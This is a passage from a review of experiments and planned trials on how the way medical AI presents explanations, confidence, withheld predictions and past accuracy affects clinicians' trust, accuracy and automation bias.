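The format changed how much the doctors trusted the AI but had no significant effect on how often they were right. Highlighted text earned the most trust and was the most popular choice, while decision trees were the least mentally demanding. Trust fell sharply when the AI was less reliable, which is what one would want. (The reported spread of ratings for the more reliable AI is almost the largest that a five-point scale allows at that average, so the exact figure may not be dependable.)

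The cases were probably too easy to show much about wrong advice. The two-point difference in accuracy is about nine answers out of 440. If each less reliable block of five cases contained at least one wrong suggestion, the doctors rejected more than three-quarters of the wrong suggestions, whereas physicians reading the X-rays in 2022 usually made a wrong diagnosis. Chu and colleagues' results can't show whether explanations help people catch errors, because every format included an explanation and they don't report accuracy separately for wrong suggestions.

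The doctors took longer with the less reliable AI, especially when it used decision trees. With decision trees, they took 107 seconds per case when the AI was less reliable and 79 seconds when it was more reliable. The researchers suggest that the doctors may have spent the extra time checking, but they didn't record what the doctors were doing.

*LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports a more encouraging result for written reasoning. Radiologists in the trial worked alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, a general language model from 2023: a single diagnosis with little or no rationale, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a detailed chain of reasoning. The researchers concluded that an explanation of the reasoning helped physicians find and correct the model's errors.

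This seems to contradict the finding that text makes people accept errors, but the two groups of readers may explain the difference. A radiologist can check each step of an argument against what they know, and most of the GPT-4 cases needed only textbook knowledge. Kayser and colleagues deliberately recruited non-specialists, who may be more easily persuaded by a fluent sentence about a scan.

An explanation is less useful for finding errors in steps it doesn't show. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists used several displays with a system that stages cancer by how far it has spread. One display let them check individual lesions and spot a wrongly marked one. It was little use for finding faults in how the system got from the lesions to a stage, because it didn't show that step. In interviews, the radiologists expressed the most trust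 in the display that most resembled clinical reasoning, but it also took more mental effort.

### Showing uncertainty

Software can show how likely it is to be wrong instead of giving reasons. The assistant in the 2022 experiment gave a confidence level between 65% and 94% with each diagnosis. These figures had no significant effect on how useful physicians found the advice or how sure they were of their own answer.

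This result is weak evidence against showing uncertainty, because the researchers chose the confidence percentages at random. Wrong advice came with as much confidence as right advice, so the percentages couldn't help anyone tell them apart. The visual explanations also varied with confidence, with tighter boxes and more typical example images at high confidence, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the number from that of the explanations.

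A confidence score helps only if it tends to be lower when the model is wrong. In the chest X-ray models that Chapagai and colleagues tested, scores tended to be only modestly lower for wrong results, but they predicted errors better than the heatmaps did. Radiologists could at least use such scores to decide which results to check first.

Clinicians also have to respond sensibly to the number. A planned trial will look at this by having about 125 obstetricians and trainees judge written cases, with the AI's prediction of premature birth shown as either a yes/no answer or a percentage risk, according to FindATrial's *How different AI displays change clinicians' confidence when predicting preterm birth*.

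### Hiding doubtful advice

If explanations don't stop clinicians from following wrong advice, the software could withhold the predictions most likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians and the same three causes of respiratory failure. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw every prediction, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones.

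These are the results for the conditions on which the model was wrong, apart from a few correct predictions that the researchers withheld on purpose to imitate an imperfect system:

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment (share of those who didn't need it) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment (share of those who needed it) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

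Withholding the predictions eliminated the extra unnecessary treatment but did not reduce the missed treatment. For every 100 treatments that patients needed, clinicians missed 31 when they had no AI and 42 when the system showed that it was withholding its prediction. Researchers who simulate such systems usually assume that people will behave in these cases as if there were no AI, but these clinicians did not.

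Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some participants read the missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the disease, although everyone in that group had first ticked a statement confirming that it didn't mean this. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn attention to the other diseases. If the software reports that heart failure is likely and defers on pneumonia, heart failure is easier to keep in mind.

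The miss rate rose 2 points from baseline among clinicians who had used decision-support software before, compared with 13 points among those who hadn't. This fits the argument about training, but the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, and the researchers did not test the difference for significance.

The test was also easier than real use, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide what to hide. A working system would have to guess, and would leave some wrong predictions on the screen.

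### Asking for an opinion first

A hospital could also require clinicians to commit to a diagnosis before they see the software's. The intensive care physicians who chose a dose first said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, while paying little extra attention to the explanations. Clinicians who have already formed an opinion can compare the advice with it, even if they don't know how the model works.

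Answering first isn't a complete defence. Readers in the large skin cancer study also did this, and still became less accurate when the researchers gave them false probabilities. The unsafe doses were extreme, whereas a wrong skin diagnosis can look reasonable. A first opinion may therefore work best against errors that the clinician would have recognised anyway. Forming one also takes time and rules out one of the main uses of detection software, directing attention during the first look.

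None of the experiments in this section randomly assigned clinicians either to answer before seeing the AI's advice or to see it immediately, with wrong advice in both groups. Such a trial would be simple to run and more useful than another comparison of heatmap designs.

### Telling clinicians how well the software performs

Some clinicians care more about how accurate the software has been than about why it gave a particular piece of advice. Its past accuracy can help them decide how much weight to give its advice in general, though it can't show them which patients the advice is wrong for.

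Showing clinicians an AI's performance figures may lower their trust as well as raise it. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians rated their trust at 4.65 when the display included these figures and 4.62 when it gave explanations based on individual features, compared with 4.95 for the Centor score, a simple checklist for the same infection. The three AI displays in the study did not differ significantly from each other, so the ratings don't establish that performance figures reduce trust. But the title reports better accuracy, even though clinicians trusted both of these AI displays less than the checklist, which is another reason not to treat a trust rating as the goal.

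A Danish trial will directly test the effect of performance information. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Fetal Growth Estimates* (2026; ClinicalTrials.gov NCT07401368), sponsored by Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen, plans to enrol 308 clinicians. According to Syfrah's copy of the registry record (2026), the clinicians will compare an AI's estimate of a fetus's weight with one from the traditional Hadlock method and choose the one they find more reliable. Half will first read brief information about the model's overall performance. As of February 2026, the trial had not begun recruiting and was due to start in June.

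The main outcome is how often clinicians choose the AI's estimate. The record also lists their confidence, whether they would recommend another scan, and how information about uncertainty affects their choice. It does not list which estimate was closer to the baby's actual weight, so the listed outcomes would show whether clinicians' reliance on the AI changed, but not whether the change was appropriate.

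ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Support in Novice's Decision-making for Ultrasound Fetal Weight Estimation (scan-AId)* describes a separate randomised trial that will compare how well beginners estimate fetal weight by ultrasound with support from either a black-box AI or a more detailed, explainable one.
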